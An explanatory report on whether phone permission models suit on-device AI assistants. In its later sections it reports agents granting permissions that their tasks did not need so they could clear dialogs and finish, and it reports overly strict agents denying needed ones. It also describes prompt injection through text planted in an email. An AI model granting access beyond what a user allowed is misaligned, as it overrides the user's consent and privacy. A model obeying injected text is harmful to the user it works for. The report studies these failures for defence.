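# Mobile Operating System Permission Models as a Template for On-Device AI Assistants

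## What phones let an app do, and what an assistant needs

A mobile operating system such as Android or iOS limits what each app may read and do. Its permission model is the set of rules that determine which data an app can access freely, which data it can access only after the user agrees, and which functions it can never use, even if the user wants it to. Google and Apple wrote these rules for people who use one app at a time.

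An AI assistant on a phone is an AI system that carries out a user's request by reading from and acting in other apps. Research papers often call it a mobile agent. A user might tell it, "Find my flight in my email, book a ride to the airport, and text Ana when I leave." That request requires three apps, probably from three companies, as well as the user's location and address book. The apps that an assistant reads or operates are its target apps. It is an open question how much of the permission model still works when one program works across all of them.

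### The sandbox

On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with all the rights of the person who logged in, so a game can open that person's tax returns. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019), in *The Android Platform Security Model*, point to ransomware as the result, because the operating system allows a program to encrypt every file its user can write to.

On a phone, each app runs in a sandbox, which keeps it from reading other apps' data or memory. Google's *Application Sandbox* explains how Android does this with user IDs, which Linux already used to keep people who share a machine out of each other's files. Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. If a torch app tries to open the mail app's database, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the IDs and blocks it. This works whatever language the app is written in, and on a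 properly configured phone an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel itself to escape the sandbox.

The iPhone also isolates apps from one another, though its mechanisms differ. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every app from an outside developer gets its own home directory, which iOS places at a random location during installation. The app cannot read other apps' files, and it has to use services that iOS provides to reach anything outside its own directory.

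A ride-hailing app would be of little use if it could reach only its own files. Permissions give apps controlled access to data and functions outside their sandboxes.

### Android's classes of permission

An Android developer lists the permissions an app may need in its manifest, a file that ships with the app. Android handles each permission according to its class. Google's *Permissions on Android* describes install-time, runtime and special classes. It groups signature permissions with the install-time ones, but they work so differently from the rest that they deserve separate treatment.

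Most install-time permissions carry little risk, and Android grants them automatically when the user installs the app. Internet access is one.

Runtime permissions cover the things people worry about, such as location, contacts, the camera and the microphone. To get one, an app has to trigger a runtime prompt, a system dialog in which the user allows or refuses access. Before Android 6.0, users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions at installation or go without the app. Mayrhofer and colleagues write that Google changed this because users were in no position to judge the requests at that moment. Android 10 added a middle option for location, "allow only while using the app", and Android 11 extended it to the camera and microphone and added a one-time grant. Android enforces the user's answer automatically. When an app requests the phone's position, the location service looks up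 the app's user ID in a central record of grants and returns the position only if the app has permission.

Android deliberately makes riskier powers harder to grant. The user must turn on what Google calls special access in the settings, for instance to let an app read every notification or install other apps, and the app can't show a prompt for it. The user must also use the settings to turn on Android's accessibility services, which are made for people with disabilities and can read the screen and tap in other apps.

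Users cannot turn signature permissions on or off. Android grants one only to an app signed with the same certificate as the system or app that defined the permission. For system permissions, this is normally the device maker's certificate. Mayrhofer and colleagues also describe privileged permissions, which manufacturers give to chosen pre-installed apps by listing them in the system image. A privileged assistant holds system permissions of this sort, which user-installed apps cannot obtain, although an assistant without them can look identical on the screen.

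Android also bundles some permissions and privileges into roles. Google's *Android roles* lists many, including roles for the browser, text messages and the assistant, and only the device maker can assign some of them. An app in the assistant role can receive context about what the user was doing when they called it up, such as the name of the app in the foreground. Google's *Preview* (2026), an advance text of revised rules for the Google Play store, generally reserves text-message permissions for the phone's default messaging app or default assistant.

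The same revision continues a long trend of narrowing what a grant covers. From 28 October 2026, an app built for Android 17 that needs a precise location only for single actions must use a location button, which the user presses each time. An app that can work with one contact must use a system picker, which lets the user share that contact without opening the rest of the address book to the app. Both controls are well designed for people, but they make the grant depend entirely on a tap and on the assumption that a person made it.

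### Entitlements, prompts and review on the iPhone

Apple's nearest equivalent to a signature permission is the entitlement, a right attached to an app's code signature. iOS refuses certain functions to apps that lack the required entitlement. Because the signature covers entitlements, nobody can add or change one after signing without invalidating the signature. Apple's own system programs use entitlements heavily, so that each can do its privileged job without full control of the device.

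iOS relies on prompts for personal data, much as Android does. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* lists calendars, contacts, photos, reminders, the camera, the microphone, Bluetooth, health data and several more, and users can withdraw access to any of these later in the settings. It also lists screen recording and keyboard monitoring for Macs, but not for iPhones. iOS apps can work in the background only through interfaces that Apple supplies, which matters for any task that has to wait.

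In addition to the technical controls, Apple has human experts review every app in the App Store, according to its *App Review Guidelines* as of April 2026. Rule 2.5.2 requires an app to be self-contained and bars it from downloading code that adds or changes features. In the European Union and Japan, developers can distribute apps through other marketplaces, but those apps must still follow rule 2.5.2, which Apple enforces there through a lighter check it calls notarization.

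### What the model takes for granted

Phone permission models depend on four assumptions about how people use phones, and assistant software makes all four less reliable.

Phones grant permissions to an app as a whole. The system records that a ride app may see the user's location, but not why the app needs it or which of the user's sentences led to the request.

The app's code is fixed, and somebody has had a chance to look at it. This holds better on the iPhone than on Android, where users can install apps from anywhere and no central body has to vet them. Even on Android, the developer signs the code, so a third party cannot quietly replace it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces the idea through sixty years of computer security schemes, whose designers all assumed that trusted code determines which requests the system will have to check.

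A phone permission specifies which resource an app can use, such as contacts, but not for what purpose. Wei and Xiong make the same complaint about email, where permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail.

In a phone app, the user starts each action. Google advises developers to wait to request microphone access until the user has opened the messaging screen and pressed the button to send an audio message. This makes sense because the user can then see why the app needs the microphone.

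Android also has a principle that users rarely notice, which Mayrhofer and colleagues call multi-party consent. An action goes ahead only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all agree. In their example, a user shares a picture from one app to another by picking the receiving app from a menu. The first app's developer has consented by building a way to share the picture, and the second app's developer by accepting pictures. The platform then gives the receiving app that picture and no access to anything else. Under this scheme, a bank can withhold its consent by not building an export button into its app.

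### The airport trip, done by hand

Suppose the user has no assistant and does the airport errand alone. The table sets out the checks on a typical phone.

| What the person does | What the system checks | What the person takes along |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the phone | PIN, fingerprint or face | Nothing yet |
| Opens the mail app and finds the booking | The sandbox lets the mail app read its own stored mail; no prompt appears | Departure time and terminal |
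| Opens the ride app and sets the pickup point | A runtime prompt for location, or the stored answer to an earlier one | Departure time and terminal |
| Types in the airport, chooses a time, accepts the fare | No permission covers the typed text; the app may require a fingerprint before it takes payment | The pickup time |
| Walks out of the door | Nothing | The knowledge of having left |
| Opens the messaging app, picks Ana, writes and sends | The messaging app's existing rights to send texts and read contacts | Nothing further |

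Each check in the middle column covers one app's access to one thing, and the right-hand column has no checks. The mail app and the ride app exchange no data. Instead, the user reads "18:40, Terminal 2" in the mail app, works out that a car at half past three would be about right, and types the terminal into the ride app. They leave out the booking reference, the ticket price and the message from their doctor because they see no reason to share them with a ride company. The user chooses what to share, and the phone has no rule for that choice.

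The same goes for the order of events. Nobody has to give the messaging app permission to detect when the phone's owner leaves home, because the owner notices.

The permission model controls what each app can access for itself, but largely leaves the movement of data between apps to the phone's user. This was reasonable because people are slow, have a fair idea of what they are trying to do, and move very little data by hand. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project that rebuilds Android around AI agents, describes how, once an agent takes over from the user, permissions protect the boundary of each app but do not follow sensitive data through the agent's working memory and the tools it calls.

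### How an assistant does it

At the centre of a current assistant is a large language model, a system trained to produce text, whose output other software turns into actions. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On a phone, the loop goes through reading the context, planning the next step, acting, and checking what happened. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a 2026 survey of programs that work through graphical interfaces, gives it in one line:

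aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is what the assistant observes at step t (usually the current screen), and mₜ is what it has kept from earlier steps. The policy π, in practice the language model, produces the next action aₜ. The tilde means that the system draws the action from a range of likely ones, so the same request on the same screen can lead to different taps. Each action changes the screen, and the loop repeats with a new observation until the assistant finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

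Pirch and colleagues describe how an assistant works internally. The software around the model keeps a list of messages, which starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model reads the list and outputs a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the result to the list, and the model then reads the whole list again, now with the text of an airline's email in it. For the airport trip, the departure time would travel from the mail app to the ride app through this list, and so might anything else that was on the screen.

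An assistant can act in another app in two ways. In a structured action, the app offers the assistant a named function with typed inputs. A ride company might offer one for booking a car, with inputs for the pickup point, destination and time. In screen automation, the assistant uses the app's ordinary screens, reading them and simulating taps and typing. Google announced both for Android in February 2026. Google's *The Intelligent OS* calls structured actions AppFunctions and describes screen automation as covering the many apps without such functions, with ride-hailing among the first categories.

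Screen automation works across apps and versions without any interface supplied by the developer, and *UIAnchor* (2026), a paper on making it more reliable, gives this as the reason it dominates research. Google advertises the same property to developers as reach with "zero code". Under multi-party consent, however, the developer agrees by writing code, as when a ride company writes a booking function for assistants. If an assistant only operates the company's screens, the company has not agreed to anything, unless the platform gives it some other way to object. Mayrhofer and colleagues also list apps that read other apps' screens and apps that inject input into them among the threats Android has to withstand. Screen automation does both, at the user's request. That request changes the moral position a good deal, but at the level of the operating system, automation and an attack can look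 much alike.

The other assumptions also fail for an assistant. Its program code may be fixed and reviewed, but the code no longer determines which requests the system will receive, because the model works those out as it runs. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes the general difficulty as one of identity, because existing systems are designed for a known party with stable intentions, and an agent's behaviour may change over time. A grant for "contacts" covers a text to Ana, but it also covers a text to everyone else in the address book. The user started the errand with one sentence, but everything after that came from the loop. Zhao and colleagues note that the loop can call tools faster than a user can inspect the calls.

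*Who Asked for My Data?* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mobile agents across Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS and found that a malicious app could obtain other apps' data through the agent even though the sandbox and permission checks worked as designed.

### Text that gives orders

The shared list of messages also exposes an assistant to prompt injection, a problem with no real counterpart in ordinary apps. Prompt injection is text or images that make an AI system reading them follow someone other than its user. Wei and Xiong give the harmless example of a document that contains the words "also copy Bob". If those words were at the foot of the airline's email, a person would ignore them, but an assistant might text Bob as well as Ana when the car arrives.

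No permission check would catch this, because the messaging app is allowed to send texts and the user did ask for one. The assistant followed a line in an email as an instruction when it should have used it only as information about a flight. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including the popular OpenClaw, that run on machines the user controls. They found that all four put trusted and untrusted text together in the model's context.

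Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Wei and Xiong think it is a mistake to rely on them, citing work that argues agents may always be vulnerable to injections. They want the system to decide what counts as an instruction before the model reads anything, and to set limits on each task that no document can widen. That seems like the right approach, since the phone's own defences never depended on apps being well behaved. But their design is formal and they have not measured it in use, so it is unclear how often such limits would make tasks fail halfway.

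### Four questions to put to an assistant

The word "permission" covers so many arrangements that it helps to break it up. Four questions do most of the work.

When a person runs the errand, the ride app has permission to use the location, the mail app has access to the mail, and the person connects the two. When an assistant runs it, the authority to connect them may belong to an app the user installed, a privileged assistant from the device maker, or the operating system itself.

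A permission grant may cover more than the task needs. The airport trip needs one email, one booking and one text to one person, but the available grants may cover the whole mailbox or the whole screen.

It is unclear how long the permission should last. If it covers only one occasion, it could run out before the user leaves the house, and Ana would hear nothing, but if it lasts until somebody remembers to withdraw it, it will still be in place long after the holiday.

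When users book a ride by hand, they, the ride app and the platform can each refuse. The user can close the app, the ride company can decline the booking, and Android or iOS can withhold the phone's location. If an assistant makes the booking, each of them may be less able to refuse, or able to refuse only if they know the assistant is there.

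## Runtime permission prompts, answered by people and by agents

A runtime prompt protects the user only if somebody reads it and makes a decision. Since 2011, when Android still asked for every permission at installation, researchers have studied how well people do this. In 2026 a group showed AI agents similar dialogs and found that the agents often tapped "Allow" for access their task did not need.

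### From install screens to grants that expire

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested the old install screen in two ways. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through in-app ads. A month later they watched 25 people in the San Francisco area install apps on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. One task was to find a coupon app, and all the top-ranked candidates requested several permissions.

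In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The proportion was almost the same in the laboratory, at four people out of 24. Ten others knew the list existed but skipped it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it.

People understood the list even less often than they read it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed. The confusion came partly from the wording. Android showed the permission to place phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of the people who saw it thought the app could charge their credit card.

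Three of the ten people who skipped the list said they used to read it. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning at the time, and Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue, in which people stop reading a warning because they see it so often. The researchers still thought the system had some value. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions, and people like these might warn everyone else through app reviews.

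Google replaced the install screen with runtime prompts in Android 6.0 to give users the context they lacked. But Android asked only the first time an app requested a permission, and applied the answer to all of that app's later requests for it. A grant lasted until the user withdrew it, cleared the app's data or removed the app. XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices* describes the result: apps asked for permissions to support minor features, few people reviewed old grants, and far too many unused apps kept their access.

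Android 11 dealt with this in two ways. It lets users grant a permission once, which suits a feature they need only once, and it withdraws sensitive runtime permissions from apps they have not opened for a few months. In December 2021, Google began extending this automatic reset to billions of older devices, going back to Android 6.0 (Google, 2021). The reset is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later, and an app can ask the user for an exemption.

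The automatic reset relies on disuse as a sign that the user no longer needs the access. An assistant that somebody uses every day would never trigger the reset, even for a permission it rarely needs. If Android counts an assistant's visit to another app as use, that app could keep its microphone access even if the user has not opened it in a year.

### How often people would have refused

Asking on first use assumes that a user's first answer predicts the later ones. To study what happens after the first request, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones ran a modified version of Android that logged every use of a permission.

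The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Most were harmless checks, such as whether the phone had a network connection. But apps also obtained sensitive data, mainly location and text messages, 5,111 times per person per day, or about 213 times an hour. Three-quarters of the requests came when the person had no sign that the app was running, often because the screen was off.

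At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request. They would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the data for what it was doing.

For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues collected decisions from 131 people over an average of 32 days. About once a day, each person's phone picked an app's recent permission request and asked whether the person would have allowed it. The answers had no effect on the app. Participants said they would have refused 60% of 4,224 requests.

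The researchers used these answers to score each permission system by how often it would have done what the user wanted. Install-time permission, which allows every request, matched the typical participant's wishes 25% of the time. Asking on first use and reusing the answer matched them about 84% of the time and required only about a dozen prompts per person.

That average combines two different groups. Just over half of the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and repeating their first answer was right about 93% of the time. The others varied their answers with the circumstances, such as whether the requesting app was visible, and repeating their first answer was right only about 64% of the time. Asking only once therefore works worst for the people who take the most care over the question.

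The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests into "allow" and "refuse", on everyone's answers. It used the type of permission, the time of day, whether the app was visible, and how often the user had refused similar requests. After 12 prompts to a new user, its accuracy reached 96.8%. Wijesekera and colleagues divided errors into privacy violations, in which an app gets data the user would have withheld, and losses of function, in which an app is denied data the user would have shared. They considered privacy violations worse because a user can grant access later but cannot take back data an app already has.

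Their classifier was never under attack, though. They assumed that no app would learn how it made decisions and shape its requests to win approval. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for ordinary apps, but much weaker for an assistant that reads text written by strangers.

People facing real dialogs refuse much less often than these studies might suggest. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people with Android 6.0 or later for six weeks and asked for their reasons just after they answered a prompt. Participants accepted 84% of requests. The gap between 60% and 16% refusal probably has several causes. Wijesekera's participants could refuse without losing anything, and they judged the requests that apps make most often, many of them in the background. A real prompt usually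 appears when someone is trying to use a feature, and refusing it may break that feature.

More recent evidence from China supports this. In a study published in 2026, researchers surveyed 525 Android users and used an app to track their permission decisions across 15 popular apps for two weeks. People who worried more about privacy did not grant fewer permissions, and people with better digital skills granted more. In interviews, participants said prompts interrupted what they were doing. So runtime prompts gave people the context they had lacked, but also appeared when people most wanted to say yes.

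### What it would take to confirm everything

The number of prompts becomes a more serious problem with an assistant, because one sentence from the user can set off a long series of actions. Suppose a user makes ten requests a day, and each request takes 20 actions, such as taps and typed entries, and needs four items of data. The airport trip is about that size, with its flight time, location, ride details and phone number. The daily number of prompts is then ten times the number of confirmations each request needs.

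| Rule | Prompts per day | Prompts in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every action | 10 × 20 = 200 | 6,000 |
| Confirm every item of data | 10 × 4 = 40 | 1,200 |
| Confirm each request once | 10 × 1 = 10 | 300 |
| One standing grant | 1 on the first day, then none | 1 |

At five seconds per prompt, confirming every action would take nearly 17 minutes a day. Prompts would arrive about every five minutes through a 16-hour day, so the user would have to stay near the phone even for errands they had delegated to save effort. Nobody would read 6,000 prompts a month carefully. A person who taps "Allow" for 199 sensible actions will very likely also tap it when the assistant is about to message the wrong Ana.

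The standing grant has the opposite fault, because one answer covers all 6,000 actions, including those the user would have refused. If the user would have refused only one in a hundred, the assistant still takes 60 unwanted actions a month without asking.

These inputs are guesses, and the totals would vary by day, but the gap between the first row and the last would still be very large. The practical options fall between those two rows. Google lets users make part of the choice through a three-way consent setting for Gemini on Android. Some researchers propose task-scoped permissions, which cover what one request needs and expire when that request is finished. Another option is to keep the individual decisions but let software predict most of them.

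### Predicting the user's answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that install-time permissions and runtime prompts both suit agents poorly. Install-time permissions require the developer to know in advance what data the program will need, but an agent works that out during the task. Runtime prompts work for apps that need a handful of resources, but an agent may need several for a single request. They therefore set out to automate the user's answers by learning each user's preferences.

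The researchers began with an online study of 205 people in the United States, two of whom they later excluded for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share certain data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. They could choose to always share, share but be asked next time, withhold but be asked next time, or always withhold. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also requested data it did not need. The researchers warned participants that this might happen.

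Almost everyone (97%) shared at least one item that the task did not need, and nobody made the appropriate choice for every item. People shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it, and still shared it more than a third of the time when they recognised that it did not.

Participants were more careful with some kinds of data, and often withheld data that a task required. They refused to share a social security number in about 46% of cases where the tool needed it. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. After seeing the assistant request unneeded data, more of them declined to give it any permanent permission to share.

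One of the predictor's two sources of information is the user's own history. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a description of the user, their stated attitudes to AI and privacy, and their earlier decisions. It then predicts "allow" or "deny" for a new request and gives a confidence score. This also works for types of data that don't appear in the history.

The other source is people with similar habits. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, predicts what one person will choose from what similar people chose. The version here places users and permission requests in a network, with links for the decisions that people have already made. It gives each user and each request a list of numbers, adjusts the lists by averaging over their neighbours in the network, and computes

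s(u, r) = eᵤ · eᵣ

where eᵤ is the list for user u, eᵣ is the list for request r, and the dot means that the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If the score s is above a threshold, the prediction is "allow". The combined system adds the most confident of these predictions to the language model's input as examples.

The predictor got 85.1% of decisions right, slightly more than either method alone. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data, so a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any history for a user, the predictor's accuracy was lower than that, at 66.9%, although it refused many of the requests that users would have refused. A history of one to four queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

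At 85.1% accuracy, the predictor would make about six wrong decisions in the invented day of 40 data requests. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have denied and denied 14.8% of those they would have allowed. If the user's preferences resembled those in the test data, the predictor would share about two items against the user's wishes and withhold about four that the user would have shared.

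Wu, Yang and colleagues can reduce these errors by having the predictor answer only when its confidence is high. Its accuracy then rises to 94.4%, but it answers only 25.9% of requests. The user would still have to answer about 30 of the 40 prompts, so the method would provide little of the automation it is meant to provide.

The predictor was right only 59.1% of the time for payment details, where it refused nearly nine in ten of the requests that users would have allowed. In the social domain, it wrongly allowed 23.3% of the requests that users would have denied. It did badly for people whose choices varied between areas of life, and its accuracy for one such person was 49%, about the same as chance. When collaborative filtering gave the language model a wrong example, the model tended to follow it.

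Other researchers have asked language models to decide permission requests based on a user's own privacy statement. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compares models with users on 14,682 decisions, using 307 privacy statements that people wrote in ordinary language. The models agreed with the majority of users up to 86% of the time. That result is useful for setting defaults, but the majority's answer is a poor substitute for a person's own consent when the decision concerns their medical records.

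### What agents do when a pop-up appears

Unlike these predictors, which only decide about access, an agent that operates a phone through its screens has a different task to complete, and a permission dialog interrupts it. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports what happens when the agent has to answer the dialog itself.

The researchers used 67 tasks in five Android apps: a calendar, a clock, a contacts app, a music player called PiMusic, and Zoom. At the third step of each task, they inserted an imitation Android permission dialog. The agent received a screenshot with numbered buttons and a text description of the same screen, so illegible text could not explain a bad decision. Its instructions covered how to tap and type but did not mention permissions.

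Each dialog belonged to one of four levels. When the task was to set an alarm, the clock app might ask at the first level to send notifications, which it needs for the alarm to go off. At the second level it asked for the user's location, to update time zones and show the weather. At the third it asked for contacts, to share alarms with friends, and at the fourth for the microphone, so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The agent should allow the first request and either deny the others or leave them to the user. Three independent experts reviewed the scenarios without seeing the results and supported denying every request at levels two to four or leaving it to the user.

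The researchers tested four models on every task at every level, for a total of 1,072 trials. They then repeated the tests with two additions to the instructions. One was a short reminder to check whether the task required the permission. The other was a longer, four-step version that ended by telling the agent to deny anything not strictly necessary. The table gives the share of requests each model allowed.

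| Model | Needed, no reminder | Unneeded, no reminder | Needed, short reminder | Unneeded, short reminder | Needed, four steps | Unneeded, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 22.7% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 68.2% | 15.7% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

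Without a reminder, GPT-5 and Doubao look much safer than Gemini, but they also failed to allow a quarter to a third of the permissions that the tasks needed. Part of the difference between the models is how readily they tap "Allow". The four-step instruction stopped nearly all the unneeded grants, but it also seriously interfered with the tasks. With that instruction, GPT-5 never let the clock app send notifications, so the user's alarm would have made no sound.

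The researchers also tested what influenced the decisions. During calendar tasks, the four models together allowed a request from the calendar app in 26 of 32 trials, but they never allowed it when the researchers changed only the app's name to PiMusic. The models did not favor built-in apps in general, since during music tasks they accepted the calendar's request slightly less often than PiMusic's.

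The models' decisions also depended on the task. In one dialog, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The models allowed this same request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They seem to have given more weight to whether the app fitted the task than to the reason stated in the dialog.

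The researchers' explanation, reflected in the paper's title, is that agents approve requests so they can clear the dialog and finish the task. This is plausible because benchmarks for phone agents mostly reward completion. Some of the models' written reasoning also fits. In one calendar trial, Doubao's text included "either works, but to proceed, let's allow it". But such text may not describe how a model reached its decision, and the researchers say their results do not establish a single root cause.

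They suggest separating the agent that does the task from whatever approves permissions, though their own results show that this would take some care. In a small test on calendar tasks, models given a separate prompt to act as a strict permission checker blocked the unneeded requests but allowed only four of the 32 needed ones. Some other combinations of model and instruction did well on the same tasks. Doubao with the four-step instruction, for example, allowed all eight needed requests and none of the unneeded ones, while the same instruction made GPT-5 refuse seven of the eight needed.

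The experiment covered one agent framework and artificial dialogs, and newer models may do better. It also did not test finished products, whose makers can pause the agent and return the phone to the user whenever a permission dialog appears. Still, no trial involved an attacker, and the agents often granted access when apps gave honest, if unnecessary, reasons for wanting the data.

### A grant that looks like the user's own

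Android records which permissions each app has been granted. If the system accepts an agent's tap on "Allow", the app gets the same access as if the phone's owner had tapped it, but the recorded grant is no longer evidence that the user agreed.

The grant also goes to the target app, which can keep it after the assistant has finished. Suppose the ride app on the airport trip asks for access to the user's contacts so that the user can share journeys with friends, and the assistant allows it without the user ever seeing the dialog. A month later, the user finds the permission in the settings and cannot tell whether they agreed to it in a hurry or the assistant granted it. The ride company may honestly believe that it has the user's consent.

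Such grants would also weaken the prediction systems. Wijesekera's classifier and Wu's predictor both learn from past decisions, on the assumption that a person made them. If the history includes an agent's answers, either system will partly learn the agent's habits and treat them as the user's preferences.

If users want an assistant to answer permission dialogs, the system should ask them for that authority separately and record the assistant's answers as the assistant's. This holds even though people delegate decisions all the time and many users answer prompts carelessly themselves. Someone who authorizes a secretary to sign for parcels has consented to those signatures, but the delivery company can see who signed, and that authority does not cover signing the deeds to a house. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to set an alarm has not agreed to share the microphone.

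### The case for keeping prompts

Users often pay little attention to permission prompts, but prompts do several things that a predictor does not. They tell the user about an app's request while the user can still refuse it. The operating system enforces a refusal whether or not the app cooperates. The user's answer is also easy to audit, because anyone holding the phone can check in the settings which apps have access to the camera. It is much harder to explain why a language model with a confidence score of 0.91 shared somebody's travel history.

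Bonné and colleagues found that people often denied a request because they knew they could allow it later. Participants were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted, so most of those grants were probably not mistakes. Users can also revoke a permission, which stops further access but does not delete data the app has already copied, such as an address book.

People also seem to want to make some decisions themselves. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, participants chose one of the two "ask me next time" options for about 55% of requests. The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, so its 85.1% accuracy applies to decisions that people were willing to hand over. Its accuracy on the rest is unknown.

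Prompts are worth keeping for assistants if they are few and a person has to answer them. A user might read ten a day, one for each request, particularly if each prompt names the data and the app that will receive it. The system could reserve any further prompts for steps that the user cannot undo, such as paying for a ride or sending a document to a stranger. It would also have to reject simulated taps on these prompts, since an agent that can press "Allow" for another app could also grant itself permissions.

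## Calls between apps, and assistants misled by what they read

A prompt that only a person can answer keeps apps from granting themselves a permission, but once an app has the permission, other apps can send it requests. An app that isn't allowed to read the address book can sometimes get names and numbers by asking an app that is. Computer scientists described this problem decades before phones had language models, and assistants have brought it back in a form that the old remedies only partly address.

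### How one Android app calls another

On Android, an intent is a message an app uses to ask another app or the system to do something. According to Google's Android Developers documentation, an intent can carry the action, the data to act on, and extra details such as an email's recipient and subject.

An explicit intent specifies the component that should receive it, such as a screen or background service in a particular app. An implicit intent specifies only the kind of action, such as showing a place on a map. Android compares the intent with the filters that installed apps declare in their manifests and starts the component that matches. If several apps match, the user picks one from a menu.

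Other apps can send intents only to the components a developer has exported. An intent filter alone doesn't protect a component, because Android delivers an explicit intent to its target even if the intent doesn't match the component's filters. Since Android 12, the system won't install an app that declares a filter without stating whether the component is exported.

An exported component can also check its caller. Android Developers recommends that a component using a sensitive permission require the same permission from any app that calls it, so that an app without access to contacts can't get them through an app that has it. A developer with several apps can limit a component to callers signed with the same key.

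It is harder for an app to identify its caller. Android Developers' *ComponentCaller* describes an interface, available since Android 15, that lets an app look up which app opened one of its screens. The lookup works only if the caller chose to share its identity, the two apps have the same user ID, or the receiving app has the platform's own signature. Some calls that return a result also reveal the caller, but a ride company often can't tell whether a browser, a game or an assistant opened its booking screen.

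Links work through intents too. If a developer marks a screen as one that a browser may start, tapping a link in an email can open the app. Android Developers' *About App Links* explains that Android verifies a link by fetching a file from the developer's website and comparing it with the app's signing certificate. If they match, later taps open the app without showing a menu. This stops a rival app from intercepting the link, but it doesn't establish who wrote the link or why somebody opened it. Android Developers therefore tells programmers to validate everything that arrives in a link and to check that the user has signed in before showing anything sensitive.

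### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy worked with the computers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared machines, in the 1970s. His *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the system let it overwrite the billing records.

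Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. If the compiler refused to write to any file in its own directory, it would block people with a good reason to write there. If it refused the billing file by name, programmers would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use. A confused deputy is a program in this position. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it on their behalf.

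Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

In Android's version, called permission re-delegation, an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it. Felt, Wang and colleagues, in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), looked for it in 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, 756 popular free ones and 100 popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held a significant permission and left a background component open to any caller. They found 320 such apps (37%), including 11 of the 16 that came with Android.

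An app can be at risk without being vulnerable, so the researchers then searched the pre-installed apps for usable paths from an open component to a protected function. They found 15, in five apps, and built a working attack for each. An app with no permissions could get the Settings app to switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on and off, and the clock to sound an alarm until the user killed it. Their search tool missed some kinds of path, so there were probably more. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

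Felt and colleagues doubted that developers would prevent this, since the harm falls on the user and the developer's own app still works. They proposed that the operating system do it, through a mechanism called IPC Inspection. When an app receives a message from a less privileged app, the system reduces the receiver's permissions to match. Their Android version stopped all the attacks they had found, although some apps would have had to request extra permissions to keep working with others.

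Google has since tightened the rules in smaller steps. In one variant of the problem, an app hides an intent inside another intent, and the receiving app launches the hidden one under its own identity. Android 12 added a debugging warning for this, and Android Developers' *Intent redirection* describes a protection that Android 16 applies by default but apps can switch off. Android's pending intent is fairly close to Hardy's capability. It lets one app give another a prepared request, which the second app can trigger but which runs under the first app's identity.

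An assistant is a harder deputy to secure than the compiler. All its authority may come from its user, but it can pick up instructions from anyone whose text it reads. IPC Inspection depends on the system identifying that a message came from a less privileged app, and a stranger's calendar invitation has no user ID or list of permissions. The phone treats the invitation as part of the calendar, which the assistant is allowed to read. If the system treated the sender as a caller and removed every permission the sender lacked, the assistant could read an airline's email but not act on it.

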